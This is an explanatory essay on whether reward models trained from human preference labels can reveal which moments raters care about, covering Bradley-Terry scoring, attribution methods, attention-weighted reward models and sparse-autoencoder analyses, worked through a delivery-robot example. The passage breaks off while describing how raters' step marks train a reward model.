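# Can reward models reveal which moments human raters care about?

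## How ratings of behavior become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning system that scores the behavior of another AI system, called the agent. Developers use one when they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it, as with scrambling an egg or answering a question tactfully. They show people pairs of behaviors, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to the answers. The agent then learns by trial and error to earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it for robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

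Because a reward model's scores are derived from human choices, some researchers use them to infer which moments the raters cared about. ("Rater" here means anyone who judges an AI system's behavior, including an overseer responsible for it.) These researchers use attribution methods to divide the score among the parts of the behavior, and if one moment receives most of the score, they infer that the raters cared about that moment. If this inference holds, developers can learn the raters' reasons with little extra work, from choices they already collect. Whether it holds depends on how choices are turned into scores, a process that loses quite a lot of information.

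### From a choice to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using a method that is still the usual starting point. At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. The record of these observations and actions is called a trajectory, and a stretch of a trajectory is called a segment. The researchers turned segments into video clips one to two seconds long and showed them in pairs to contractors, who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Contractors could choose either clip, rate the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers didn't use the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

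That answer is a preference label. It records only which segment the rater preferred, or that the two tied. It does not record the rater's reasons, which moments influenced the choice, or how strong the preference was.

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor, and a rater compares two segments of four steps each. In segment A the robot sets off, clips a chair, straightens up and arrives. In segment B it runs clear of everything but stops short of the door. A reward model that has already learned from many other comparisons gives the steps these scores:

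| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sets off: 0 | clips a chair: −3 | straightens up: 0 | arrives: +1 | −2 |
| B | sets off: 0 | runs clear: 0 | runs clear: 0 | stops short: −1 | −1 |

To get from scores to a prediction, Christiano and colleagues added up the steps and put the two totals, R(A) and R(B), into the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

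P(rater chooses B) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Here exp x means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With totals of −2 for A and −1 for B, the formula gives 0.368 / (0.135 + 0.368), so the model predicts a choice of B with probability 0.73. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other.

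Training uses the same formula to infer scores from raters' choices. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the robot example, where the model gives B a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks B and 1.31 if the rater picks A. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce these penalties across the labels. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that one in ten is random, with either choice equally likely. This would lower the robot prediction from 0.73 to about 0.71, and it caps every prediction at 0.95.

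The formula uses only the difference between the totals. Adding a point to each of the eight steps changes the totals to 2 and 3 but leaves the prediction at 0.73. Neither a step score of −3 nor a total therefore has any meaning by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about reward models in general.

The label on A and B constrains their total scores but not how each total is divided among the steps, which makes it harder to tell from a reward model which moments raters cared about. Scores of (−2, 0, 0, 0) for segment A, which assign the whole penalty to setting off, would predict the choice as well as (0, −3, 0, +1). Distinguishing between them requires labels on other segments, where a robot clips a chair and never arrives, or arrives without clipping anything. If every robot that clips a chair also has to straighten up afterwards, no number of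 labels will separate the two events, and the model could assign the −3 to either step, or half to each.

The Bradley-Terry model still dominates practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*. Reward models for language models, however, usually score the whole response rather than adding up step scores. As *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains, the standard recipe uses the network's output at the final token (a word or a piece of one) as that score and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Some robotics researchers have dropped the Bradley-Terry formula. *Robometer*'s (2026) reward model takes in both videos at once and predicts the label directly, which raised its measure of how well the model ranks trajectories from 0.325 under Bradley-Terry to 0.655. Such a model's prediction may depend on how a moment in one clip compares with a moment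 in the other, which adding up step scores within a single clip would miss.

### Ways to divide a score

An attribution gives each part of an input a number that measures how much that part contributed to a model's output. Reward models are convenient to study this way because there is only a single number to explain. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models, contrasts this with a language model's distribution over some 50,000 tokens. Below, R is the reward model's score, x is the whole input and xᵢ is one part of it, such as a pixel, a sensor reading or a step.

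Attention weights are the cheapest candidates, because the model computes them anyway. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, combines information from many positions by taking a weighted average, and the share each position gets is its attention weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward model in which these weights multiply the step scores directly:

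R = Σ wₜ rₜ

where rₜ is the score of step t and wₜ is the average attention that all the steps give to it. The weights are never negative, so they do not show whether a moment raised or lowered the total, and a step with a large weight and a score of zero contributes nothing.

A gradient, ∂R/∂xᵢ, measures how much the score would change for a tiny change in one part of the input. It has two known troubles. Gradients are noisy: Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that in an image classifier they can swing sharply between two pictures that look identical to the eye. Their remedy was to add random noise ε to the input n times and average the results:

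SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂R/∂xᵢ, taken at x + εₖ

SmoothGrad improved little beyond about 50 noisy copies of the input. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) gets one number per step from a reward model by adding up the absolute SmoothGrad values for everything the agent saw and did at that step, which again drops the sign.

The other trouble is saturation. Imagine that the robot's reward model deducts three points for any contact with furniture, gentle or hard. At the moment of the clip the score is then flat. Pushing the robot a millimeter further into the chair changes nothing, so the gradient is close to zero at the very event that cost three points. Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets around this by choosing a baseline input x′, here perhaps a segment in which the robot passes well clear of the chair, and collecting the gradients along the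 straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂R/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At some point on that line, the robot first touches the chair and the score drops, and the sum includes that drop. The attributions add up exactly to R(x) − R(x′).

Occlusion needs no calculus. It replaces one part of the input with something neutral and records the difference:

occlusionᵢ = R(x) − R(x with part i replaced)

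Replacing the clip with an uneventful step raises segment A's total reward from −2 to +1, so the clip's attribution is −3. The predicted chance that the rater chooses B falls from 0.73 to 0.12. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied a version of this method to reward models for Atari games by blurring one region of the screen at a time.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Build up the input one part at a time, in every possible order, and give each part the average change it makes on joining:

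φᵢ = average over all orders of R(S and i) − R(S)

where S stands for the parts already in place. The cost is steep, since the number of combinations doubles with each added part. A survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, puts the practical limit for an exact calculation at around 20 parts.

When the score is a plain sum of steps, as in the table, occlusion and Shapley values both assign −3 to the clip and +1 to the arrival. They differ when events depend on each other. Suppose the robot earns its point only if it arrives and still has the parcel. If the baseline has neither, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give half a point to the parcel and half to the arrival. If the robot has the parcel in the baseline but has not arrived, integrated gradients gives the whole point to the arrival. Occlusion gives a full point to each,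 two in all, though the robot earned only one. Sarpong and Commey work through the two integrated-gradients cases with a product of two numbers and conclude that both results are valid because they make different comparisons. They also warn against reading most attributions as causal effects without further assumptions, which users seldom state.

### Four questions that sound alike

Talk of "the moment that mattered" can mean any of four things:

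1. Which moments did the reward model use?
2. Which moments moved the rater?
3. Which moments does the rater say mattered?
4. Which step caused the task to fail?

Attribution methods address the reward model. In segment A, they point to the clip.

A critical event is a moment without which the rater would probably have judged differently. The labels can't show which moments are critical, because they record only the choices the rater actually made. Suppose this rater was uneasy about the lurch as the robot straightened up, took it for a loss of control, and would have forgiven the bump if the recovery had been smooth. Suppose also that the lurch would have put the rater off even without the bump. Then the critical event is the lurch at step 3, which has a score of zero.

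In Karalus's method, the rater gives a preference and also marks each step of both segments as important or not. These marks are called critical-event annotations. The rater in the corridor may well mark the step where the robot hits the furniture, because that is an obvious thing to object to, while a vague unease about a lurch is hard to name. The attribution and the annotation would then agree, but both would be wrong about what influenced the rater.

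The cause of a failure is a fact about the task and doesn't depend on what anyone thought of it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of language-model agents and defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a trajectory has several, the paper uses the earliest. Segment A has none, since the robot arrived. Segment B might have one at step 2, if the robot chose a long route there and its battery ran out at step 4. But the reward model's only deduction in B is at step 4, where the robot visibly stops. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) deliberately uses reward to locate the cause of failure, taking the step with the lowest reward as its guess for the decisive error. That guess would be wrong for segment B if the decisive error was at step 2.

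People find failure hard to annotate too, even though it may be the most objective of the four. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours annotating 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their answers. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes such step-by-step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

### Where the chain can break

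Inferring what a rater cared about from an attribution depends on three links: from the rater to the label, from the label to the reward model, and from the reward model to the attribution.

The label records little about the rater's judgment. A rater who hated the whole clip and one who hated only the lurch both write down "B", so their entries in the training data are identical. The label may also be unstable. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course notes that raters' preferences drift during labeling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number, contrary to the usual assumptions of rational choice theory. The Bradley-Terry model can still be useful. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems about right.

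Training a reward model on raters' labels requires an assumption about how raters judge. Adding up step scores with equal weight assumes that raters do something similar, and that each step's score depends only on what is happening at that step. Kim and colleagues doubt both assumptions, because people watch a clip in order and give more weight to remarkable moments. Other work questions the sum itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two segments that each lose a point per step and total −2. The sum predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either, yet the paper's authors suspect that most readers would prefer one of them. Their alternative scores a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fell short of the best ones available, and it predicts that preference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*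 (2022) found that the regret model did better than the sum in tests with human preferences. If raters do judge by regret, then a model that fits their labels with summed rewards is scoring the wrong quantity, and an attribution will divide up that quantity.

A reward model can also produce the right scores using the wrong rule. Michaud and colleagues trained one on the true reward, without human error, in a small grid world where the agent earned a point for covering a goal block. A gradient map suggested that the model was ignoring part of what it needed, so they built test inputs by hand. When they removed the goal block, the output stayed near 1. The model had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible, which produces correct scores as long as there is only one goal and the agent hides it on arrival.

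For the last link, from reward model to attribution, researchers call an attribution faithful if it matches what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human approval measures only plausibility. More plausible explanations also don't guarantee a better model. In the experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), they did not mean that image classifiers relied less on shortcuts.

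Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and call for judging faithfulness by degree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives one concrete test. An attribution must predict, within some tolerance, what happens to the output when someone intervenes on the input, and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention. However, there is no single agreed measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that several measures in current use rank the same pair of explanations differently.

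An attribution that highlights the clipped chair looks plausible, because people dislike robots that hit furniture. It is faithful only if the collision lowered the score. A reward model that had learned to penalize the lurch, or the sound of a chair leg scraping, could produce the same −2.

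## The case for reading key moments from a reward model

Asking raters which moments matter to them is the simplest way to find out, but it takes their time, which is the first reason to consult a reward model instead. Kim and colleagues trained their Preference Transformer, which gives every step a weight as well as a score, on 100 to 1,000 labels per task, each a choice between two three-second segments. Labeling took at most ten minutes for most tasks, and between one and two hours for the slowest. Each segment has 100 steps, so 100 labels, with two segments each, cover 20,000 steps. Raters who had to mark every step as important or not, as in Karalus's method, would make 20,000 decisions instead of 100, although a good interface would let them mark whole stretches at once.

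Labels are even more plentiful for text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts from existing votes, publication decisions and prizes.

The case also depends on raters giving some of the 100 steps more weight than others, because otherwise there would be no key moments to find. Kim and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's work on how people remember experiences, and an eye-tracking study of Atari players, who took longer and moved their eyes more in situations that could bring a large reward or penalty. The players were choosing their own next move rather than judging someone else's, so this study is only suggestive. But if raters do judge by a few moments, those moments should affect the labels. Segments with a collision will lose more often than similar segments without one, and a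 model that can weight some steps above others will predict the labels better if it puts weight on the collision.

Labels may even hold information that raters could not put into words. Spangher and colleagues predicted people's judgments of texts in three ways: with programs that check a text, with those programs plus written criteria that a language model applies, and with a language model trained directly on the texts and judgments. Direct training improved the predictions in all seven fields they studied, so the programs and criteria did not capture everything behind the judgments. They estimate that the programs and criteria capture at least 85 percent of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in humor, creative writing and peer review.

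This is probably the best argument for learning from labels, but it doesn't show that raters can't explain their judgments. Algorithms built on language models wrote the criteria, and nobody asked the voters and editors for theirs. Spangher and colleagues don't go so far as to call the gap tacit knowledge. In practice, nobody can read whatever lies in the gap out of the model as a stated reason, because it has no description. Attributing a judgment to a moment avoids this problem because it only requires identifying the moment. However, a rater can also identify a moment without explaining it.

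### How Preference Transformer weights a moment

Most reward models for robots score each step using only what happens at that step. Preference Transformer instead processes the segment in order and produces a summary for each step that depends only on that step and the steps before it. It computes the step's reward, rₜ, from this summary. In the corridor example, straightening up could therefore get a different score after a collision than on a clear run.

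A second component, the preference attention layer, then looks at the whole segment at once. From each step's summary it computes two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. The match between the query of step i and the key of step t determines how much attention step i gives to step t:

aᵢₜ = exp(qᵢ · kₜ) / Σₛ exp(qᵢ · kₛ)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the sum over all steps s makes the attention that step i gives out add up to one. The importance weight of step t is the average attention it gets from all H steps in the segment:

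wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ aᵢₜ

These weights also add up to one. The segment's score, Σ wₜrₜ, replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. If all the weights are equal and each reward depends only on its own step, the model reduces to the standard one, apart from a change of scale.

Suppose the model keeps the scores from the corridor table and gives the four steps of segment A weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. Clipping the chair contributes 0.6 × −3 = −1.8 and arriving contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for a total of −1.6. If segment B has weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, its total is −0.7, and the predicted chance that the rater chooses B is 0.71. With equal weights of 0.25, the totals would be −0.5 for A and −0.25 for B, and the chance would be 0.56.

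Training adjusts the rewards and weights together until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The method is attractive because, if large weights fall on the events that raters cared about, the model has identified those events from choices alone.

The raters' choices do not uniquely determine the weights, though. If segment A's weights were 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the reward for clipping the chair were −6 instead of −3, the total would still be −1.6 and the prediction would be the same, but the largest weight would fall on straightening up, which contributes nothing to the score. Labels on other segments narrow the options, as they do for a plain sum, but there is more to determine here because each step's contribution is the product of two learned numbers. That product, wₜrₜ, would be a better guide to what moved the score than wₜ alone, but Kim and colleagues base their claim about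 critical events on wₜ.

### What the maze results support

Their main test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk through a maze to a goal. Kim and colleagues trained reward models on human labels, trained agents on the resulting rewards, and scored the agents on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert's. They compared Preference Transformer with a model that scores each step alone and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that also carries information forward from earlier steps. The LSTM came from research on multiple instance learning, which infers scores for parts of a sequence from labels on the whole. Both baselines add up their step rewards with equal weight. Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with labels from a script, which chose whichever segment had the higher total under the true task reward. The scores below are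 averages over four mazes:

| Source of labels | Each step scored alone | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Script | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |

Agents trained on the true task reward scored 58.79. Using human labels, Preference Transformer closed most of the gap between the baselines and the true reward, which is a good reason to take it seriously as a reward model. Its lead was smaller on robot-arm tasks, where it scored 74.66 against the baselines' 72.81 and 68.69.

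These scores are much weaker evidence about which moments raters care about. Once the reward model was ready, Kim and colleagues gave the agents only the step rewards rₜ, not the weights, and they list using the weights in agent training as future work. Learning with weights may well have produced better step rewards, but an agent's score can't show which moments the reward model weighted most.

The bottom row of the table also casts doubt on the idea that the model succeeds by matching human attention. The script counts every step's reward equally, yet Preference Transformer scored almost twice as high as the model that scores each step on its own. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer shapes the reward better because it uses history. That seems right, so a good part of its advantage in the maze could have nothing to do with how people weight moments.

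The results on their walking and hopping tasks fit the idea better. When human labels replaced scripted ones, the average score fell from 79.60 to 62.43 for the model that scores steps alone and from 85.56 to 70.98 for the LSTM, while it rose from 80.10 to 83.72 for Preference Transformer. One would expect this if people judge in a way that equal weights miss. But the drops all came from Hopper, a one-legged robot whose scores varied widely between runs. On one Hopper dataset, the model that scores steps alone averaged 11.56 with a standard deviation of 30.27.

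The direct evidence about critical events is a figure that plots the weights over two segments from a large maze. In the successful one, the weight spikes as the ant turns right to reach the goal. In the other, the ant gets stuck in a corner, and the weight spikes as the ant flips over. The reward instead rises as the ant approaches the goal and falls when it flips. Kim and colleagues also provide videos in which the edge of the frame brightens as the weight rises. They conclude that the attention layer captures the events critical to the human decision.

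A viewer would certainly pick out the turn and the flip. The flip probably did affect the labels, since the raters' instructions were to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading away from the goal. But Kim and colleagues, who called these events critical, also did the labeling. That was reasonable, because crowd workers can be careless and these tasks need expertise. It gave them clean labels, but the raters already had views about which events should matter. They did not mark moments as they rated, so there is no record to compare the spikes with. Two segments also can't show how often a spike falls on an uneventful step or how often a flip produces no spike. In the terms introduced earlier, the figure shows that the weights are plausible. Whether attention weights are faithful is a separate question, which researchers have tested mostly on other models.

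Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raise a further doubt about the maze scores. They avoided D4RL, the collection of tasks that includes AntMaze, because earlier work had found that agents can do well on it even with incorrect rewards. On a task in which a robot arm has to close a box, they plotted Preference Transformer's step rewards against the true ones. The learned rewards varied more than the almost flat rewards from a model that scores each step alone, but they were still far from the true rewards. They blame the labels, which cover whole segments and so make the attention weights hard to interpret.

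### Three attention curves instead of one

*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also learns from labels alone but changes what the model attends to. A rater might care about how the robot's actions relate to its situation (its state), for example whether the gripper's force suits the object. PrefMMT has one transformer for the sequence of states in a trajectory and another for the sequence of actions, followed by a layer in which each sequence attends to the other.

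With 100 human labels per task, agents trained on PrefMMT's rewards averaged 56.42 in AntMaze, compared with 41.08 for Preference Transformer. On robot-arm tasks, they averaged 73.11 percent success, compared with 62.34 percent. Zhao and colleagues reused Kim and colleagues' labels for the maze and walking tasks. On the four tasks where another method's agents did better, Zhao and colleagues compared the models' predictions with human choices on 50 new pairs of trajectories, and PrefMMT's correlated more closely with those choices. This is evidence that PrefMMT predicts choices well, though a model can do so with the wrong rule.

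Zhao and colleagues also interpret the attention weights as showing what influenced human judgment. On a successful maze run, attention to states jumps at step 23, when the ant changes direction and approaches the goal, and at step 93, just before the last corner. On a failed run, attention to actions jumps at step 53, when the ant flips over, and stays high until step 84 while it struggles on the ground. When a robot arm closes a window, attention between states and actions rises as the arm starts reaching for the handle and again as it starts to push.

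These readings are sensible, but it's hard to see what would have counted against them. With three curves, there is a fair chance that at least one peaks near any event a viewer recognizes. In a failed attempt to close the window, attention rises over the first 32 steps, while the arm reaches for the handle, and rises further as the arm swings about aimlessly. Zhao and colleagues count both stretches, which together cover the whole clip, as meaningful.

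PrefMMT's attention weights are also less directly connected to the score than Preference Transformer's weights. In Preference Transformer, wₜ multiplies the reward for step t, so you can calculate that step's share of the total. In PrefMMT, the attention weights mix lists of numbers that pass through more layers before the model outputs a reward, and the score is the unweighted sum of those rewards. A high attention weight therefore has no fixed effect on the score.

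### Weights that do not come from the raters

A few hundred labels are consistent with many ways of dividing a score among steps. Some researchers therefore add outside information about which steps are likely to matter. This can improve the reward model, but its weights then partly reflect the added information, not just the raters' labels.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take their weights from a world model, a transformer trained to predict what the environment will do next. It never sees a preference label. They reason that people attend selectively when they evaluate behavior, that a viewer will attend to the steps that best summarize what happened, and that those are the steps most useful for predicting the rest. So they run the world model over a segment and take its average attention to each step, αₜ, as that step's importance.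 They then add up the reward model's current step rewards to get a total, G, and divide it in proportion to importance:

target for step t = αₜ × G

A second training penalty, added to the usual one for mispredicted labels, pulls each step reward toward its target. Segment A has a total of −2, so if the world model's attention to its four steps is 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the targets are −0.2, −1.0, −0.6 and −0.2. The last step, the arrival, gets a negative target even though it was the only good thing in the segment. Because attention is never negative, every target has the same sign as the total, and the label penalty has to pull the rewards for good steps in a bad segment back up.

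On robot-arm tasks, the method, called Hindsight PRIOR, had an average success rate 66 percent as high as that of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 53 to 56 percent for four other methods. On one task, opening a window, it did better with a fifth of the labels wrong than PEBBLE, the method it builds on, did with perfect labels. Dividing the total evenly among the steps worked about as well as PEBBLE, so the attention weights contributed something. But they were not enough by themselves, since the agent learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made the second penalty so large that the labels hardly counted.

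Verma and Metcalf conclude that a state's importance for prediction is a strong proxy for its contribution to a preference. Their experiments can't establish this for people, because all the labels came from a program with no selective attention, which added up a hand-written reward and chose the larger total. In their limitations section, they acknowledge assuming that what is important for the world model's predictions is also important to an arbitrary human, and they leave the comparison with what people focus on to future work.

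The moments that best predict what happens next can differ from those that decide a rater's choice. The moment when a delivery robot starts to veer toward a chair predicts much of what follows, so a world model might give it a large weight, while the rater notices only the bump. If the robot blared its horn at a passer-by and carried on as before, the horn would predict almost nothing but might decide the rater's choice.

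Gao and colleagues take their weights from an expert demonstration. For each step in a segment, their method searches the demonstration for the most similar combination of state and action and measures the distance, dₜ. Steps closer to the expert's behavior get larger weights:

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(−dₛ/τ)

The setting τ controls how sharply the weights favor the closest steps, and 0.7 worked best. The weights enter the Bradley-Terry formula as they do in Preference Transformer, but they are fixed before training on the labels begins.

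With a single demonstration and 100 labels, agents closed the box in 46.8 percent of attempts, compared with 0.8 percent for Preference Transformer. When Gao and colleagues ran a test with 200 labels from experienced annotators, the success rates were 56.4 percent against 19.2 percent for closing the box and 70.0 percent against 39.2 percent for sweeping an object into a target. The researchers suggest that the method works because a few key states drive human preferences and the weights pick out those states.

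The demonstration is extra information about how to do the task, though, and that alone could explain much of the improvement. The weights also favor steps that resemble the demonstration, so they can miss what raters notice. An expert never clips a chair, so a step in which the robot clips one will be far from anything in the demonstration. If the distances for the four steps of segment A are 0.2, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the weights are about 0.42, 0.03, 0.13 and 0.42, so the collision gets only 3 percent of the weight. The method can still learn a useful reward, since it teaches the agent what progress looks like, but it gives little weight to the sort of event that makes a rater reject a segment.

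In both methods, the weights would be the same whatever the raters chose. They may be good guesses about people, but the researchers put them in, so we learn nothing about the raters by finding the same weights in the trained model.

### Readable features in text

Researchers who study language models look for attributes that recur across thousands of responses, such as an apology, a refusal or a bulleted list, rather than for the decisive moment in one response. They ask which of these attributes raise or lower the score.

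Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. At each token, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. This restriction tends to produce features that correspond to something recognizable. To name a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate it most.

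*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early study of this kind by Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann, examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on conversations Anthropic had collected from human raters. They extracted 32,000 features from each of six layers, estimated how much each feature affected the score, then removed the 300 most promising one at a time and scored the responses again. One feature corresponded to the phrase "I don't know", and removing it raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others corresponded to web addresses, which lowered the score, and to conceding that the user was right, which raised it. A correct answer about the capital of France scored higher with "Thank you. No problem!" added to it. The features did not account for all the differences in score, and the search covered only the 2,000 pairs of responses with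 the largest gaps.

A reader of the post searched the training data for web addresses and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://", against 199 in which only the preferred one did. The model's penalty on web addresses therefore has a clear basis in the raters' choices, but the counts don't show why the raters chose as they did. They could have been rejecting invented links, or answers that sent the user elsewhere, rather than addresses as such. The penalty on "I don't know" has a weaker basis, with 230 pairs against 165, so a strong effect in the model is a poor measure of how strongly the raters felt. A commenter under the post guessed that this model was simply crude, and would have been surprised to find the same faults in the one behind ChatGPT.

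Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, runs a response through the first half of a language model, converts the internal state at the final token into sparse features, and computes the score as a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is how active feature i is, and wᵢ is a weight learned from preference labels. Each feature's contribution is its term in the sum, so no separate attribution method is necessary. A feature that GPT-4o described as harmful or illegal advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores barely changed. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. SARM scored 73.6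 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and the best comparison model scored 72.5.

This is good evidence about the reward model, at least about the last step of its calculation. It is weaker evidence about the raters, partly because the feature names are imprecise. The texts that activate SARM's "ethical considerations" feature include a stock closing line that invites further questions. If raters liked polite endings, a reader of SARM's explanation could wrongly conclude that they cared about ethics. SARM also takes its features from the final token, so a term in the sum shows that something in the response raised or lowered the score, but not where it occurred.

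Other work has the same emphasis. *SAFER* (2025) searches a reward model for safety-related features and uses them to poison or clean up preference data. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from a small set of features inside a language model. On a test of truthfulness, four of its ten strongest features relate to judging whether a statement is correct, including one for untrue remarks and one for joking.

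It is also possible to skip the reward model and look for the features in the labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets. For each pair of responses, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Each dataset got 32 features, with about four active for any pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept the descriptions that held up on new examples. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant:

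| Dataset | Attribute of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (users compare chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | Declines to give an opinion | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's conversations) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
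| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

These few features predicted the labels with a score of 0.672, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full reward model scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. They also showed that raters' preferences differ between settings, with jokes helping a response on Reddit but hurting it in HH-RLHF.

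This is useful to a developer whether or not the features are the raters' reasons, because a reward model will learn any attribute that predicts the labels. On LMArena, the penalty for refusals came largely from pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent). In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also use sparse features to find out, before training, what a model will learn from a dataset. They found, for instance, that training on Dolci, a popular open dataset, made a model easier to trick into unsafe answers, and they describe ways to subtract an unwanted attribute from the reward.

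The difference between a predictor and a reason matters more to someone who wants to understand the raters. Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them. The sustainability result shows how a correlation can mislead. The raters seem to have marked down responses that mentioned sustainability because it was irrelevant to what the user had asked, but the feature recorded the topic rather than its irrelevance. After reading the examples, the researchers found this explanation likelier than hostility to environmental concerns, and three quarters of the raters had placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

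Movva and colleagues were able to check their features against explanations that some of the Community Alignment raters had written for their choices, which the method had not used. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the pair's active features. It found a match in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. So the features do reflect something that raters say about their choices. But the match rate for inactive features suggests that the language model counted loose matches, and even so, two fifths of the explanations matched no active feature. Movva and colleagues point out that the explanations are often brief and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning, so a mismatch could come from a flaw in either the explanation or the features. Even a perfect match would not identify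 a moment in the response. A rater who writes that one answer was more practical has described the whole response, and any of its sentences could have decided the choice.

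## The case for asking raters to mark the moments

A rater who marks a sentence in a response or a step in a robot's run gives more specific information than one who writes that a response was practical. If two raters reject corridor segment A, one because of the chair and the other because of the lurch, they give the same label, but the first would mark step 2 and the second step 3.

Marks come directly from the raters whose concerns a researcher wants to understand. A mark depends only on the rater noticing what mattered and reporting it, without a label, a reward model and an attribution method in between. Researchers can also check marks by asking other people to mark the same run and counting how often they pick the same step. Training a second reward model on the same labels would be a much weaker check, because both models could learn the same wrong rule.

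Perhaps the best argument for marks is that they can identify a moment the reward model never learned to detect. An attribution divides up a score, so it should give nothing to an event that left the score unchanged. Suppose the delivery robot blares its horn in only two of 100 labeled pairs, or the model's input has no sound. The horn will probably not affect the score, so attributions will miss it even if it decided the rater's choice both times. The rater can mark it the first time it happens. Unlike labels alone, marks can also separate events that always occur together, such as clipping a chair and straightening up afterwards.

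All of this assumes that raters know what influenced their ratings. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, call this into question. Even if raters do know, they must be able to mark the moments, and developers need a way to use the marks.

### Training a reward model on marks

In *Tell me why*, a rater's marks for a segment form a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each important step. A rater who objected to the chair would give segment A the list (0, 1, 0, 0). Karalus asks about whole steps rather than single sensor readings because few people can interpret a laser scanner's raw output, and there would be far too many readings to review.

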